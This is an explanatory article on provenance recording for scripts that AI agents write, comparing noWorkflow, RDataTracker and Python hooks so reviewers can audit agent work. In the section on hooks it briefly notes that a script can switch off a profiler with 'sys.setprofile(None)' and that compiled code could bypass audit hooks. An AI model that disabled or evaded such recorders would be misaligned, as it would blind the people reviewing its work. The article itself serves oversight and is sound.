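# Language-level provenance capture for scripts written and run by AI agents

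## What a trace of a script run records

Provenance is the recorded history of how a value or file came to be. The word comes from the art trade, where it means the documented ownership of a painting or sculpture. People in computing use it for much the same purpose, to judge from an object's origin whether they can trust it. *PROV DM*, the provenance standard from the web standards body W3C, defines it broadly to include the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing or influencing something. A narrower definition is enough for programs. *Making Provenance Work for You* (Lerner, Boose and colleagues, 2022) describes data provenance as the history of a data item from when it was collected or computed to its present state.

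Language-level provenance capture (language-level capture for short) records this history from inside the interpreter, the program that executes a script in a language such as Python or R. The recorder logs which statements and functions ran, which values they used, and which variables and files they produced. The record of one run is called a script trace. Researchers built noWorkflow (for Python) and RDataTracker (for R) for scientists who had produced a figure with their own script and later could not work out how.

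AI agents now write and run the same kind of script. An agent is a language model plus the software that carries out the actions the model requests. Each action, such as running a command or editing a file, is a tool call. Often nobody reads the script before it runs. A scientist could at least remember what the code was meant to do, but someone reviewing an agent's work has only the files it left behind, the log of its tool calls, and any other records someone arranged to keep.

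### The operating system and the interpreter

A program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. A recorder in the kernel can log these calls from every program on the machine and join them into an operating-system graph. The graph's nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and its edges are reads, writes and starts. Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues (2017) give an example from CamFlow, their recorder for Linux, in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*. A process reads a file, sends the information over a network connection, and then updates the same file with what came back. If the graph had only one node per file, the file would be its own ancestor. CamFlow therefore adds a new node each time information flows into a file or process, so the graph holds successive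 versions of each and contains no loops.

Kernel records have the great advantage of working for any program in any language. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) rate them as more robust than application-level records for security work but harder to interpret. In *noWorkflow*, a 2017 paper on the tool of the same name, Pimentel, Murta and colleagues report the same trade-off for scientists. Operating-system tools need no work from the user, but it is hard to connect what they collect to what the experiment was about.

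Generality matters a lot for agents. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a kernel recorder because tracing inside the agent's own software captures only the events that software exposes. A script that the agent writes on the fly, or a background process that the script starts, can change files without appearing in such a trace. In one controlled scenario, the kernel recorder reconstructed a chain of influence that passed between processes through a file, which the application's own trace did not show.

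A recorder inside the interpreter can capture the variable that received a file's rows, the function that changed them and the line that wrote them out. At the system-call level, a recorder captures only a process called `python3` reading one file and writing another. In *noWorkflow*, the 2014 paper that introduced the tool, Murta, Braganholo and colleagues make this their main argument against relying on system calls. But when a script starts a separate compiled program, a language-level recorder captures little more than the command and what it returned.

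### Definition, deployment and execution

When noWorkflow appeared, workflow systems, in which scientists connect ready-made modules, already had prospective provenance, which is the recipe, and retrospective provenance, which is the account of one run. Murta and colleagues argued that scripts need more, because a script runs in whatever environment is on the machine. They took their three terms from the phases of software engineering.

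Definition provenance is the structure of the script: its function definitions, their arguments, and the function calls in its text. A tool can extract this without running the script.

Deployment provenance describes the environment a script runs in, which consists of the operating system, the environment variables, and the libraries with their versions. Murta and colleagues show why it matters with a 39-line weather prediction script that imports four modules but depends on 703. If an unrelated installation silently updates one of them, the same script may give a different result on its next run, and the cause won't appear in the source code.

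Execution provenance is the log of what ran. Its basic unit is the function activation, one executed call of a function with its arguments and return value. A line inside a loop that appends a row to a list contains one function call, which belongs to definition provenance. If the loop runs a thousand times, it produces a thousand activations, each with its own argument, and these belong to execution provenance. noWorkflow links definition, deployment and execution provenance to a numbered trial, its name for one recorded run of a script. According to its progress messages, the noWorkflow package collects deployment provenance first, then the other two together.

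How much each kind of provenance adds depends on who wrote the script. When an agent wrote it, the tool-call log often already contains the script's text, so definition provenance adds structure to something a reviewer could have read anyway. The log lacks execution provenance. Deployment provenance deserves more care than it got in the scientific setting. Murta and colleagues collect it once, right before the script starts, because they reason that libraries very rarely change during a run and that programmers are advised against changing them. They also want to limit the extra time or storage that capture adds. This is reasonable for a script that runs from top to bottom and exits, but the assumption that libraries stay fixed is weaker for an agent that may install a package halfway through a long session.

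### Coarse and fine

The literature divides capture into coarse and fine, but sources use the two words differently. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey for security researchers, calls system-level capture coarse and keeps "fine" for tracking information inside a process. Murta and colleagues use the words in nearly the opposite way. They say system calls produce a very large number of very fine-grained events, and the coarse option is to treat the whole script as a black box. In the survey, the words describe how deep into a process the record goes, while Murta and colleagues use them for the size and number of the events.

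Even among people who record scripts the scale moves. Lerner and colleagues count the script, its input and output files and its plots as coarse, and the data used and produced on each executed line as fine. In noWorkflow, as Pimentel and colleagues describe it, the coarse setting already includes function activations with their parameters and return values. The fine setting adds variables and the dependencies between them. Their example is a line that builds a list of months by generating twelve numbers and adding one:

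```python
months = np.arange(12) + 1
```

By default, noWorkflow records that `np.arange(12)` returned the numbers 0 to 11. At the finer setting, it also records that `months` held 1 to 12, which would help someone looking for an off-by-one error.

*Towards dimensions and granularity in a unified workflow and data provenance framework* (2025) instead proposes counting how many of seven standard questions a record can answer, which at least ties granularity to use. For scripts, "detail level" is a clearer term, meaning how far capture goes into functions and loops. More detail can make the record very large. When Murta and colleagues profiled their 39-line weather script, they counted 156,086 function activations, most of them deep inside libraries that the scientist never wrote and would never inspect.

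### How agents run code

A scientist typically types the name of a script and waits. Agents have several habits, and each leaves the code in a different place.

The tidiest case is a saved script, which the agent writes to a file and then runs. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, counted 153,496 commands that acted on the environment in sessions of one model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Writing a file with the shell command `cat` made up 29.2% of these commands, writing text to a file with `echo` 4.5%, and running Python 21.2%. Not all of those files were scripts, and other models may well behave differently. But in these sessions the model wrote whole files more often than it edited them in place (the usual stream editor, `sed`, accounted for 2.2%). Overwriting a file destroys the previous version unless someone kept a copy.

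An agent can also run a program without saving it to a file by putting it in the command, either as a one-liner or as a heredoc, a shell notation that feeds several lines of text to a program. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, compared agents with different sets of tools on two collections of office tasks. In the collection covering professional analysis in banking, consulting and law, agents with only a shell submitted a median of 12 lines per call but only 1.5 shell commands, because most of the text was an embedded program. On these tasks, GPT-5.5 used a heredoc in 82.7% of its shell calls and Opus 4.8 in 16.8%. A recorder that attaches only to saved script files would miss a good deal of GPT-5.5's work and less of Opus 4.8's.

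A notebook's interpreter keeps running between tool calls and holds its variables in memory, so a value used in the tenth call may have been created in the second. The text of the tenth call then doesn't show where the value came from. Shells can also persist. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reproduces a tool description, given to the model, of a shell whose state carries over from one command to the next. This problem arose early in recorders for scientists, and both noWorkflow and rdtLite, the R package of Lerner and colleagues, can record interactive sessions as well as scripts.

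Finally, a shell command may start several other programs at once, with the output of one feeding the next. On the second collection of tasks in the Microsoft study, set in a simulated software company, the median call from a shell-only agent contained four commands in two lines. Mak and colleagues sorted the commands using a list of programs that includes `python`, `git` and compression tools such as `gzip`. They counted from the text of the commands, and they warn that the text does not establish what was executed. For example, a loop that appears once in the text may run many times or not at all.

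Agents' reliance on the shell looks likely to last. In the same study, agents with only a shell outscored agents with only purpose-built tools by 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points on the software-company tasks and by 4.8 to 7.4 on the professional ones. Agent products differ in how much they do through the shell. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) describes Claude Code and OpenCode as having separate tools for reading, writing and editing files, Codex as pairing a shell with a file editor, and SWE-Agent as working mainly through the shell. The paper, which studies agents that reproduce social-science results, analysed the logs by splitting each shell command into its parts and labelling `python`, `Rscript` and `make` as code execution. It kept the body of each heredoc as a single unit. This kind of log analysis can establish that a program ran, but not what happened inside it.

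### What a reviewer asks afterwards

Someone who inspects the files after an agent has finished will want to know what changed, which inputs were used, which line of the script made the change, and whether it can be undone.

Ordinary agent software may not record even which files a script touched. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) quotes a shell tool's description, written for the model, which states that the tool "does NOT track which files the shell touched" and recommends running `git status` or `git diff`. Git, the version-control program, can show how files under its control differ from a saved version and restore the saved text, but it does not record which input a new number came from.

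To find the inputs and lines behind a result, the reviewer needs dependency links, which are recorded claims that one value or file was derived from another. Following the links back from a result gives its backward lineage, and following them forward from an input gives its forward lineage, everything derived from that input. Lerner and colleagues demonstrate both on a short R script about cars. Backward lineage for a table of four-cylinder cars returns the three lines that led to it. Forward lineage returns the line that created the table and the later lines that used it, directly or indirectly, down to the plot. It leaves out the lines that built the tables of six- and eight-cylinder cars, because those tables do not depend on the four-cylinder one. When an input turns out to be wrong, the reviewer needs its forward lineage.

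Undoing a change requires a snapshot, which is a saved copy of an intermediate value or file, because links alone can't restore an overwritten file. The snapshot of a file has to be taken before the script overwrites it.

### A worked example

The following made-up script is the kind an agent writes when asked to subtract returns from sales, tidy a table of exchange rates and compress an old file. Each CSV file has two columns and no header, and `sales.csv` and `returns.csv` list the same products in the same order.

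```
 1  import csv, subprocess
 2  def load(path):
 3      with open(path, newline="") as f:
 4          return list(csv.reader(f))
 5  def save(path, rows):
 6      with open(path, "w", newline="") as f:
 7          csv.writer(f).writerows(rows)
 8
 9  sales = load("sales.csv")
10  returns = load("returns.csv")
11  rates = load("rates.csv")
12  net = [[s[0], float(s[1]) - float(r[1])] for s, r in zip(sales, returns)]
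13  clean = [row for row in rates if row[1]]
14  save("net.csv", net)
15  save("rates_clean.csv", clean)
16  subprocess.run(["gzip", "old.csv"], check=True)
```

Line 12 subtracts returns from sales, product by product. Line 13 drops any currency without a rate. Line 16 starts `gzip`, a separate compression program, which writes `old.csv.gz` and then deletes `old.csv`. The call to `csv.reader` on line 4 appears once in the text and has three activations, one for each input file.

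The true dependencies are few:

| Result | Derived from | Lines in the main part of the script |
|---|---|---|
| `net.csv` | `sales.csv` and `returns.csv` | 9, 10, 12, 14 |
| `rates_clean.csv` | `rates.csv` | 11, 13, 15 |
| `old.csv.gz` | `old.csv` | 16, with the work done inside `gzip` |

Python reads three inputs and writes two files, so there are six possible dependency links between them. Three are true. The other three (from `rates.csv` to `net.csv`, and from `sales.csv` and `returns.csv` to `rates_clean.csv`) would be false links, meaning that neither file influenced the other. The script reads all three inputs before it writes anything, so the order of reads and writes doesn't show which input fed which output.

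In the table, "influenced" refers to content. Changing a figure in `rates.csv` would not change any figure in `net.csv`, although if `rates.csv` had been missing, the script would have stopped at line 11 and never written `net.csv`.

The files also differ in how easily a reviewer could undo the run. Decompressing `old.csv.gz` restores the contents of `old.csv`. But if the folder already contained a `net.csv`, line 6 erased its contents when `save` opened it for writing, and they may not be recoverable from the script or its inputs.

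## Recording a Python script run

To record the example script with noWorkflow, a user types `now run script.py` instead of `python script.py`, without changing the script. How the tool then records the run depends on its version. *Provenance from Scripts* (Pimentel, 2021), a doctoral thesis by noWorkflow's main developer, distinguishes three versions. Version 0 is the tool that Murta and colleagues published in 2014. Version 1 kept version 0's way of logging function calls and added a finer-grained mode. Version 2, which installs today, replaced the recording mechanism. Version 1 is the easiest to follow because it runs its stages one at a time.

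### The stages of a run

noWorkflow gives the run a trial number and, on first use, creates a folder called `.noworkflow` beside the script. It then parses the script into an abstract syntax tree, a data structure that represents code as nested statements and expressions. From the tree it extracts the definition provenance, including any global variables that each function uses. The example script yields `load(path)` and `save(path, rows)`, and under `load` the calls to `open`, `csv.reader` and `list`. noWorkflow also stores the source text of each function separately, so that someone comparing two trials can find which functions changed. Version 1 reads the script's bytecode as well, meaning the low-level instructions that the interpreter executes, but only the finer mode makes use of it.

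Deployment provenance comes next and includes the host name, processor type, Python version and environment variables. An agent's environment variables often include access keys, which would also go into the record.

noWorkflow then searches for every library the script could load, using a standard Python module called `modulefinder`. It follows the imports in the script, then the imports in those modules, and so on. This can take a while. PyPI's *noworkflow 1.9.3*, the Python Package Index's page for a July 2017 release, reproduces a log in which noWorkflow registers 1,369 modules for a small demonstration script. In another sample on that page, about 18 of the trial's 19.5 seconds passed before the script started. Pimentel reports that one viewer at a demonstration thought the script had frozen.

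The script runs only after that. noWorkflow registers a profiler, a function that the interpreter calls whenever another function starts or returns. The profiler records the time, the arguments and any global variables involved at each start, and the time and the return value at each return. noWorkflow keeps only calls in which the caller or the called function belongs to the user's script. In the weather script that Murta and colleagues use as an example, it therefore logs that a user's function called `data.append`, but not what `data.append` called in turn.

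The profiler doesn't report file contents, so noWorkflow also replaces Python's `open` function with its own. The replacement copies the file if it already exists, calls the real `open`, and makes another copy afterwards. To work out which function opened the file, noWorkflow keeps a stack of activations that haven't returned yet and attributes the file to the one on top.

In the example script, this replacement preserves the old version of `net.csv`. When `save` opens the file for writing on line 6, noWorkflow copies the file before the real `open` empties it, and the `now restore` command can later bring the old version back. The replacement exists only inside the Python process, so it doesn't intercept the files that `gzip` opens in a separate process. noWorkflow therefore records the call to `subprocess.run` on line 16 but copies neither `old.csv` nor `old.csv.gz`.

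### What ends up on disk

The `.noworkflow` folder holds two stores. One, which the developers call the content database, holds copies of file contents. Each copy is named by the SHA1 hash of its contents, which is 40 hexadecimal characters long. The first two characters name a subfolder and the other 38 name the file, a scheme that Murta and colleagues took from Git. If the same contents appear again, noWorkflow stores the hash but doesn't make another copy. In the sample listing on the PyPI page, five of the eleven trials have the script hash beginning `9f13b9b3`, so all five share one copy of the script.

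Everything else goes into SQLite, a relational database that is stored in a single file and needs no server. Pimentel describes separate tables for trials, function definitions, modules, environment variables, function activations and file accesses, among others. Each row in the file-access table records the file's name, the mode in which the script opened it, the time, the activation responsible, and the file's hashes before and after. If the two hashes are the same, the file's contents did not change.

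With invented figures, the main activations in the example script would look roughly like this:

```
 9  load(path='sales.csv')       returned [['apples', '120'], ...]
10  load(path='returns.csv')     returned [['apples', '5'], ...]
11  load(path='rates.csv')       returned [['EUR', '1.08'], ...]
14  save(path='net.csv', rows=[['apples', 115.0], ...])
15  save(path='rates_clean.csv', rows=[['EUR', '1.08'], ...])
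16  run(['gzip', 'old.csv'], check=True)
```

This record is much more readable than a list of system calls. A reviewer can see which rows went into `net.csv` and which line of the script wrote them. But the record doesn't show how lines 12 and 13 produced those rows.

### Links guessed from order

Without a record of how values moved between variables, the default mode has to fall back on the order of function activations. If `save` ran after `load`, then what `save` wrote may depend on what `load` returned. Pimentel shows how this goes wrong with the last few lines of a toy script:

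```python
final = process(n)
if DRY_RUN:
    final = 7
print(show(final))
```

`show` runs after `process`, but its result depends on the result of `process` only when `DRY_RUN` is false. When `DRY_RUN` is true, the script discards that result and passes 7 to `show`, so inferring a dependency from the execution order would be wrong.

The results are worse for the example script because it reads every input before it writes anything. Inferring links from the order of operations therefore produces all three false links along with the true ones. The default mode is no better than a log of file reads and writes for linking this script's inputs to its outputs.

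Apart from file copies and a record of the environment, the 2014 noWorkflow tool and version 1 in its default mode record only function calls. Version 1's finer mode and version 2 record more, although some papers describe noWorkflow as recording only function calls.

### The Tracker mode

Murta and colleagues give the command for the finer mode as `now run -e Tracker script.py`. The 2017 PyPI page lists the option as `-e Tracer`, so anyone using an old installation may need to try both.

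This mode adds a tracer, a kind of function that debuggers normally use. The interpreter calls it for every line as well as for every function call and return. noWorkflow combines these line events with its earlier analysis of the bytecode, which shows which variables each line reads and which it assigns. For the main part of the example script, the two together give:

| Line | Assigns | Reads |
|---|---|---|
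| 9 | `sales` | |
| 10 | `returns` | |
| 11 | `rates` | |
| 12 | `net` | `sales`, `returns` |
| 13 | `clean` | `rates` |
| 14 | | `net` |
| 15 | | `clean` |

We can then find what contributed to `net.csv` by working backwards. Line 14 passed `net` to `save`. Line 12 was the last to assign `net`, and it read `sales` and `returns`. Lines 9 and 10 assigned those by calling `load` on `sales.csv` and `returns.csv`. This path doesn't include line 11, so `rates.csv` isn't linked to `net.csv`. The same procedure starting from line 15 leads back through lines 13 and 11 to `rates.csv` alone, so none of the three false links remains.

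Computer scientists call this program slicing, and the selected lines a slice. A static slice uses only the text of the program. In Pimentel's toy script, it would have to include both assignments to `final`, because either might supply its value. A dynamic slice uses a record of what ran. If `DRY_RUN` was true, the last assignment set `final` to 7, so the slice leaves out `process`. When a loop reassigns a variable, the recorder has to treat each assignment as a new version with its own dependencies.

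The Tracker mode also stores the value of each variable. In the example script, a reviewer could inspect the value `clean` had after line 13 without working out which call received it.

Version 1's approach has several weaknesses, which Pimentel lists as reasons for abandoning it. It analyses code line by line, so it is imprecise when one line contains several operations, and it does not handle an operation that runs over several lines. Line 12 of the example fits on one line, but an agent might well have laid it out like this:

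```python
net = [
    [s[0], float(s[1]) - float(r[1])]
    for s, r in zip(sales, returns)
]
```

The calculation is the same, but the record could now lack the link from `sales` to `net`. A reviewer can spot this when the trace lists no dependencies for a variable but the code that assigns it reads other variables.

Line events also fire inside imported libraries, which slows the run even if the user only cares about their own code. Bytecode can change with any Python update, including patch releases. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / gems-uff/noworkflow issues and pull requests*, a copy of noWorkflow's issue list, includes a crash with the message `KeyError: 'CALL_FUNCTION_VAR'`, which names a bytecode instruction that Python 3.6 removed.

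### Version 2

Version 2 drops both the profiler and the tracer. It parses the script, inserts its own recording calls into the syntax tree, and compiles the altered tree. The script file stays as it was. Following the pattern that Pimentel gives, the call on line 9 of the example would become something like this:

```python
NOW.call(ACT, C1, load)(
    NOW.argument(ACT, A1)("sales.csv")
)
```

`NOW` is the recorder and `ACT` is the activation in which the call takes place. `C1` and `A1` identify this particular call and argument in the source text. In earlier versions, a profiler event gave only a function's name, so if a script defined `show` twice, noWorkflow couldn't determine which definition had run. Giving every point in the text an identifier removes this ambiguity. This would matter for a long script in which an agent defined a function, then pasted in a corrected version further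 down without deleting the first.

Version 2 records individual evaluations, each of which is the value that one piece of code had at one moment. In the expression `x + 1`, the pieces are `x`, `1` and the whole sum. Inside a loop, the same piece has a new evaluation on each pass. Because the recorder works with expressions, the way the code is divided into lines no longer matters.

noWorkflow 2 records two kinds of dependency between evaluations. A derivation means that the script computed one value from another, as the sum in `x + 1` derives from `x` and `1`. A reference means that two evaluations are the same object in memory. After `backup = rates`, for example, there are two names but only one list, and changing the list under one name changes it under the other. noWorkflow 2 makes evaluations that refer to the same object share the same members, and it logs changes to individual members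 with a marker of when each happened. It can then reconstruct the whole list at any moment without having copied it each time. According to Pimentel, the other script recorders that handle data structures in general copy the entire structure at every step. That claim dates from 2021 and comes from the developer of the tool, though it rests on a systematic survey of the field.

Version 2 also changes how noWorkflow records libraries. `modulefinder` follows every import it can find in the text, including ones the script would never reach. If a script uses one graphics library when it is available and another otherwise, `modulefinder` lists both. It misses libraries that a script loads by passing a name to a function at run time. It can also alter results because it loads the modules it finds. Pimentel gives the example of Seaborn, a plotting library that at the time changed the look of charts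 made with another library, Matplotlib, as soon as a script imported it. If `modulefinder` loads Seaborn before the script starts, charts that should have the old look get the new one.

Version 2 instead adds a hook to Python's import system and records each module when the script imports it. This partly addresses the earlier concern about agents that install packages as they work. If a script installs a library and then imports it, noWorkflow 2 records the module that the script loaded. But the hook depends on the details of Python's import system, which changed completely between Python 2 and Python 3.

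### What installs today

The current package page from Murta and colleagues offers release 2.1.2. The instructions for installing with `pip` specify Python 3.8 and warn that `pip` may install an older release. For the newest release, the page directs users to the source code, which the developers tested with Python 3.12.4. The page doesn't cover Python 3.13 or later. Version 1.9.3 supported Python 2.7 and 3.5, both long out of maintenance. Trials now have long unique identifiers instead of sequential numbers, which should make it easier to combine runs that several agents recorded on different machines.

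noWorkflow can run on a recent Python version without recording all of its syntax. Version 2 needs separate recording code for each kind of syntax, and it skips anything it doesn't recognise. The Ecosyste.ms copy of the issue list, which appears to date from mid-2024, has open requests to collect `match` statements, asynchronous code and type hints. It also lists a bug that raises an error on any class that inherits from another, and one that loses the values from `yield from`. The developers may have fixed some of these since. Unlike a crash, a skipped `match` statement is easy to miss, because the only sign of it is a gap in the record between two lines that ran.

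Anyone setting up noWorkflow for an agent would benefit from installing it from source on Python 3.12 and running it on a few dozen of the agent's past scripts to check for errors and for gaps in what it records.

### Other places to attach a recorder

Developers building a recorder today have more options than noWorkflow's developers had in 2014. The table shows what six of these options would capture from three lines of the example script on Python 3.12.

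| Method | Line 9, `sales = load("sales.csv")` | Line 12, the subtraction | Line 16, `gzip` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sys.setprofile` | The call to `load` and the rows it returned | Nothing | The call to `subprocess.run` and the Python functions it calls |
| `sys.settrace` | The call, the return, and each line inside `load` | One or more line events | The same, with each line inside those functions |
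| `sys.monitoring` | The same, or less if the builder chooses | Line events, and each call to `float` with its argument | The same, or less if the builder chooses |
| Audit hook | The path and mode of the file | Nothing | The command and its arguments |
| Rewritten syntax tree | The argument, the call and the result | Every value, down to each `float` result | The call and its return value |
| Static analysis | That `sales` comes from `load` | That `net` comes from `sales` and `returns` | The command, if it appears in the text |

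The standard functions `sys.setprofile` and `sys.settrace` register a profiler and a tracer, and noWorkflow 1 relied on both kinds of hook. Each function applies to one thread at a time, and a thread can have only one profiler and one tracer. A script that starts a debugger or measures its own test coverage may therefore replace the recorder's hook. A tracer's line event fires just before the line runs, so the recorder has to wait for the next event to read any value the line assigns.

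For compiled functions, the profiler event includes the function but not its arguments or result. Murta and colleagues say that noWorkflow's default mode captures the array returned by NumPy's `arange`. Since `arange` is compiled, noWorkflow would have needed to get that array from some other source.

`sys.monitoring`, added in Python 3.12 by PEP 669, is a newer interface for the same job. Several tools can use it at once. A builder can turn on events only for chosen functions, and can turn off an event at one place in the code after it has fired. Turning events off this way greatly reduces the overhead of monitoring loops, but the recorder then captures only the first pass. The interface reports the first argument of each call, and it reports return values for Python functions but not for compiled ones. The recorder has to fetch local variables from the interpreter itself. `sys.monitoring`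 would be a sensible basis for something like noWorkflow's default mode on current versions of Python, but a builder would still need slicing or something similar to get dependency links.

PEP 578 added audit hooks to Python 3.8 for security purposes. Python calls the hook just before certain sensitive operations, such as opening a file, importing a module, starting another program or making a network connection. A recorder needs to copy a file before an `open` call empties it, and the hook runs early enough to do this. Python has no matching event for closing a file, so the recorder needs another trigger to copy the finished version. Audit hooks provide no information about variables, and they aren't called when a compiled library opens files without going through Python.

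Unlike the other hooks, an audit hook stays in place until the process ends, and ordinary Python code cannot remove it. This is useful when nobody has read the code. An agent's script could disable a profiler with the single line `sys.setprofile(None)`, perhaps only because the agent copied a recipe for speeding up slow code. An audit hook isn't a security barrier, though, because code that uses compiled extensions to tamper with the interpreter's memory could still bypass it.

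Rewriting the syntax tree gives the most detail about the script's own code but none about code the recorder didn't rewrite. It needs the source text, which must be encoded in UTF-8 for noWorkflow 2.

Static analysis examines a script's source code without running it. The best-known example for data science is Vamsa, which Namaki and colleagues published in 2020. It aims to find which columns of a dataset were used to train a machine-learning model. Pimentel describes it as inferring dependencies between variables from the source code, then matching them against a knowledge base of patterns. Someone has to add facts about the library to that knowledge base, because the text `model.fit(X, y)` doesn't show that `X` holds the inputs and `y` the answers.

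Static analysis adds nothing to the script's running time, and it works on scripts that have already run without a recorder. This is useful for agents because the tool-call log usually contains the code. But static analysis can't establish which branch of an `if` ran, what any value was, or what file names the script built while running. If the script edits or downloads its own input list, the analysis can show very little about which inputs it used.

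### Where links go missing

Some failures affect nearly all language-level capture, whichever hook it uses, and the most widespread comes from compiled libraries. Most of the heavy work in a data-analysis script happens inside NumPy, pandas or scikit-learn, much of it in compiled code. The recorder captures each call as one step, with a table going in and a table coming out. If an agent had written line 13 of the example with pandas, as `clean = rates.dropna()`, the trace would link `clean` to `rates` correctly but wouldn't show which rows the call removed. A trace with this problem shows dependencies only between whole tables.

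Changes in place cause trouble of a different kind. Many recorders create a new version of a variable only when the script assigns to it. Consider an agent that wants to keep a backup before making a change:

```python
backup = rates
rates[0][1] = "1.00"
save("rates_backup.csv", backup)
```

`backup` refers to the original list rather than a copy, so the file will contain the changed rate. A recorder that tracks only assignments to variable names would show `backup` as unaffected by the second line. noWorkflow 2 should record the change correctly because it tracks shared references and the second line assigns to a member of the list. Changes made inside a library call are harder to record. For example, calling `rates.dropna(inplace=True)` in pandas removes rows from `rates` without an assignment in the script. The trace has missed a change if a variable's last recorded value differs from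 the value that the next function received and no recorded step lies between them.

Murta and colleagues explain that version 1 also omits imported modules by default, collecting execution provenance only from the main script. They suggest moving heavy calculations into a separate file to keep the record small. An agent that follows good practice by putting its functions in `utils.py` and calling them from a ten-line `main.py` would unintentionally leave most of its work out of the record. noWorkflow also omits functions and variables whose names start with an underscore. This was convenient for scientists choosing what to record, but Python programmers conventionally name internal helper functions this way, and language models have learned the convention from them. The trace of such a script contains calls whose results have no recorded origin, and a reviewer who doesn't know the rule could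 easily mistake this for a fault in the tool.

Large values are hard to compare even when noWorkflow captures them. UCSC OSPO's *noWorkflow as an experiment management tool*, a 2023 report on a summer project at the University of California, Santa Cruz, describes new functions that list everything that contributed to a chosen variable and compare two trials. The comparison works for single numbers but marks arrays and data frames only as a "complex type". The report also lists as future work detecting a change inside a dataset whose file name stays the same. This is odd because noWorkflow hashes every file that passes through its version of `open`. A library may have opened the data from compiled code, bypassing that version. Before relying on the trace, it would be wise to check that the file-access table has a row for each input file the script is known to use.

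### Rules for library functions

Recording every memory operation inside compiled libraries would fill the gap they leave in the record, but it would be very slow and take a lot of storage. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (Zhao, 2025) proposes describing what each library function does to its data and having the recorder apply that description. The proposed system, XProv, treats all data as arrays with labelled positions, so that the same description can work for pandas, NumPy and a database.

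The proposal relies on a distinction between direct and indirect influence. Suppose an operation turns table A into table B, where a is a cell in A and b is a cell in B. Both definitions use the versions of A that have the same value in a and still produce B. Cell a directly influences b if, in at least one of these versions, changing a to any other value would change the value in b. Cell a indirectly influences b if, in at least one of these versions, changing a to at least one other value would change the value in b or remove b from the output.

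Zhao illustrates this with `dropna`, applied to a table of people's ages and numbers of children. One person is 35 and has two children. The 2 in the output depends directly on the 2 in the input and indirectly on the 35, because `dropna` would have removed the whole row if the age had been missing. Likewise, in line 13 of the example script, the currency code in each row of `rates_clean.csv` depends directly on the code in `rates.csv` and indirectly on the rate beside it.

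Writing out such links for every cell would take a lot of space, so XProv would attach tags to each function that limit which links are possible. The tag "slice", applied to rows, means that each output cell depends only on input cells from the same row. It applies to `dropna` and to a filter that keeps people over 30. It does not apply to rescaling a column to run from 0 to 1, because every result depends on the column's smallest and largest values. In machine learning, rescaling a dataset before dividing it into training and test data leaks information from the test data into the training data. A recorder with these tags could flag the rescaling step.

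In the current design, people write the tags. For untagged functions, Zhao suggests learning the pattern from repeated calls. If a function has always returned each input plus one over a varied set of tests, the system would assume that each output cell depends on the matching input cell. Zhao acknowledges that no finite set of tests can prove this dependency for a function whose workings are hidden. XProv would therefore log where each rule came from, so that users can decide how far to trust it. A learned rule might be good enough for spotting possible leaks, but a program that reorders operations to save time would need an exact one.

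The paper presents a plan and early ideas, and nobody can yet install XProv in place of noWorkflow. For agent scripts, the hand-written tags look more promising than the learned rules, since a few hundred functions from pandas and NumPy probably account for most of the library calls that agents make. Learning a rule requires rerunning an unknown function on other inputs, which is harmless for arithmetic but not for a function that also writes to a file or sends data over a network. A wrong rule would also put false links into the trace, and reviewers could not tell them from recorded links unless the display distinguished the two.

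## Recording an R script run

RDataTracker does for R roughly what version 2 of noWorkflow does for Python. It parses the script, adds recording calls to the parsed code, and runs the result in the standard interpreter. *RDataTracker* (Lerner and Boose, 2014) describes an early version that required scientists to add many commands to their scripts to specify what to record. An agent could add these commands itself, but then the trace would hold only what the agent chose to record. *Using Introspection to Collect Provenance in R* (Lerner, Boose and Perez, 2018) describes a version that doesn't need them.

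Introspection is a running program's ability to examine its own code and state, and R supports it unusually well. For example, an R function can find out how its caller wrote each argument. Other researchers had recorded R scripts by modifying the interpreter, which makes the information easier to reach. Lerner, Boose and Perez instead wrote an ordinary package so that scientists could keep using standard R.

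### From statement to graph

RDataTracker first lists the variables that each statement uses and the ones it sets. Finding the ones it sets takes care because R has five assignment operators and a function called `assign`. An assignment can also be part of a larger statement, as in `if (DRY_RUN) final <- 7`, where the text doesn't show whether the assignment will run. RDataTracker puts `final` on a separate list of variables that the statement may have modified. It prepares these lists before the script starts, so it needs to analyse a statement inside a loop only once.

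RDataTracker then passes the statements one at a time to R's `eval` function, which executes them. When a statement has finished, RDataTracker adds a node for it to the data derivation graph and draws an edge from the previous statement's node to record the order. It also draws an edge from each variable the statement used. Two functions may each have their own variable called `x`, so RDataTracker searches R's environments, the tables that hold variables, to find the right one. It then creates a new node for each variable the statement set. If a script assigns to `rates` twice, the graph has two nodes for `rates`, and later statements that use `rates` link to the second.

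A script may also use a variable that existed before the script started. RDataTracker creates a node for this variable and marks it as coming from the existing environment. When an agent keeps an R session open between tool calls, this mark lets a reviewer tell which values were left over from earlier work.

The example script from the first section could look like this in R, which names the columns `V1` and `V2` when a file has no header:

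```r
1  sales <- read.csv("sales.csv", header = FALSE)
2  returns <- read.csv("returns.csv", header = FALSE)
3  rates <- read.csv("rates.csv", header = FALSE)
4  net <- data.frame(sales$V1, sales$V2 - returns$V2)
5  clean <- rates[!is.na(rates$V2), ]
6  write.csv(net, "net.csv", row.names = FALSE)
7  write.csv(clean, "rates_clean.csv", row.names = FALSE)
8  system2("gzip", "old.csv")
```

Leaving out the edges that only show order, its data derivation graph would be:

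```
sales.csv       ->  line 1  ->  sales
returns.csv     ->  line 2  ->  returns
rates.csv       ->  line 3  ->  rates
sales, returns  ->  line 4  ->  net
rates           ->  line 5  ->  clean
net             ->  line 6  ->  net.csv
clean           ->  line 7  ->  rates_clean.csv
                    line 8
```

This graph contains the three true links between R's inputs and outputs and none of the three false ones. RDataTracker produces it even at its lowest detail level, whereas noWorkflow's default mode could infer links only from the order of function calls. Line 8 has no files attached because `gzip` runs in a separate process.

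RDataTracker saves the graph as a JSON text file that follows the W3C's PROV standard:

| In the data derivation graph | What it represents | In PROV |
|---|---|---|
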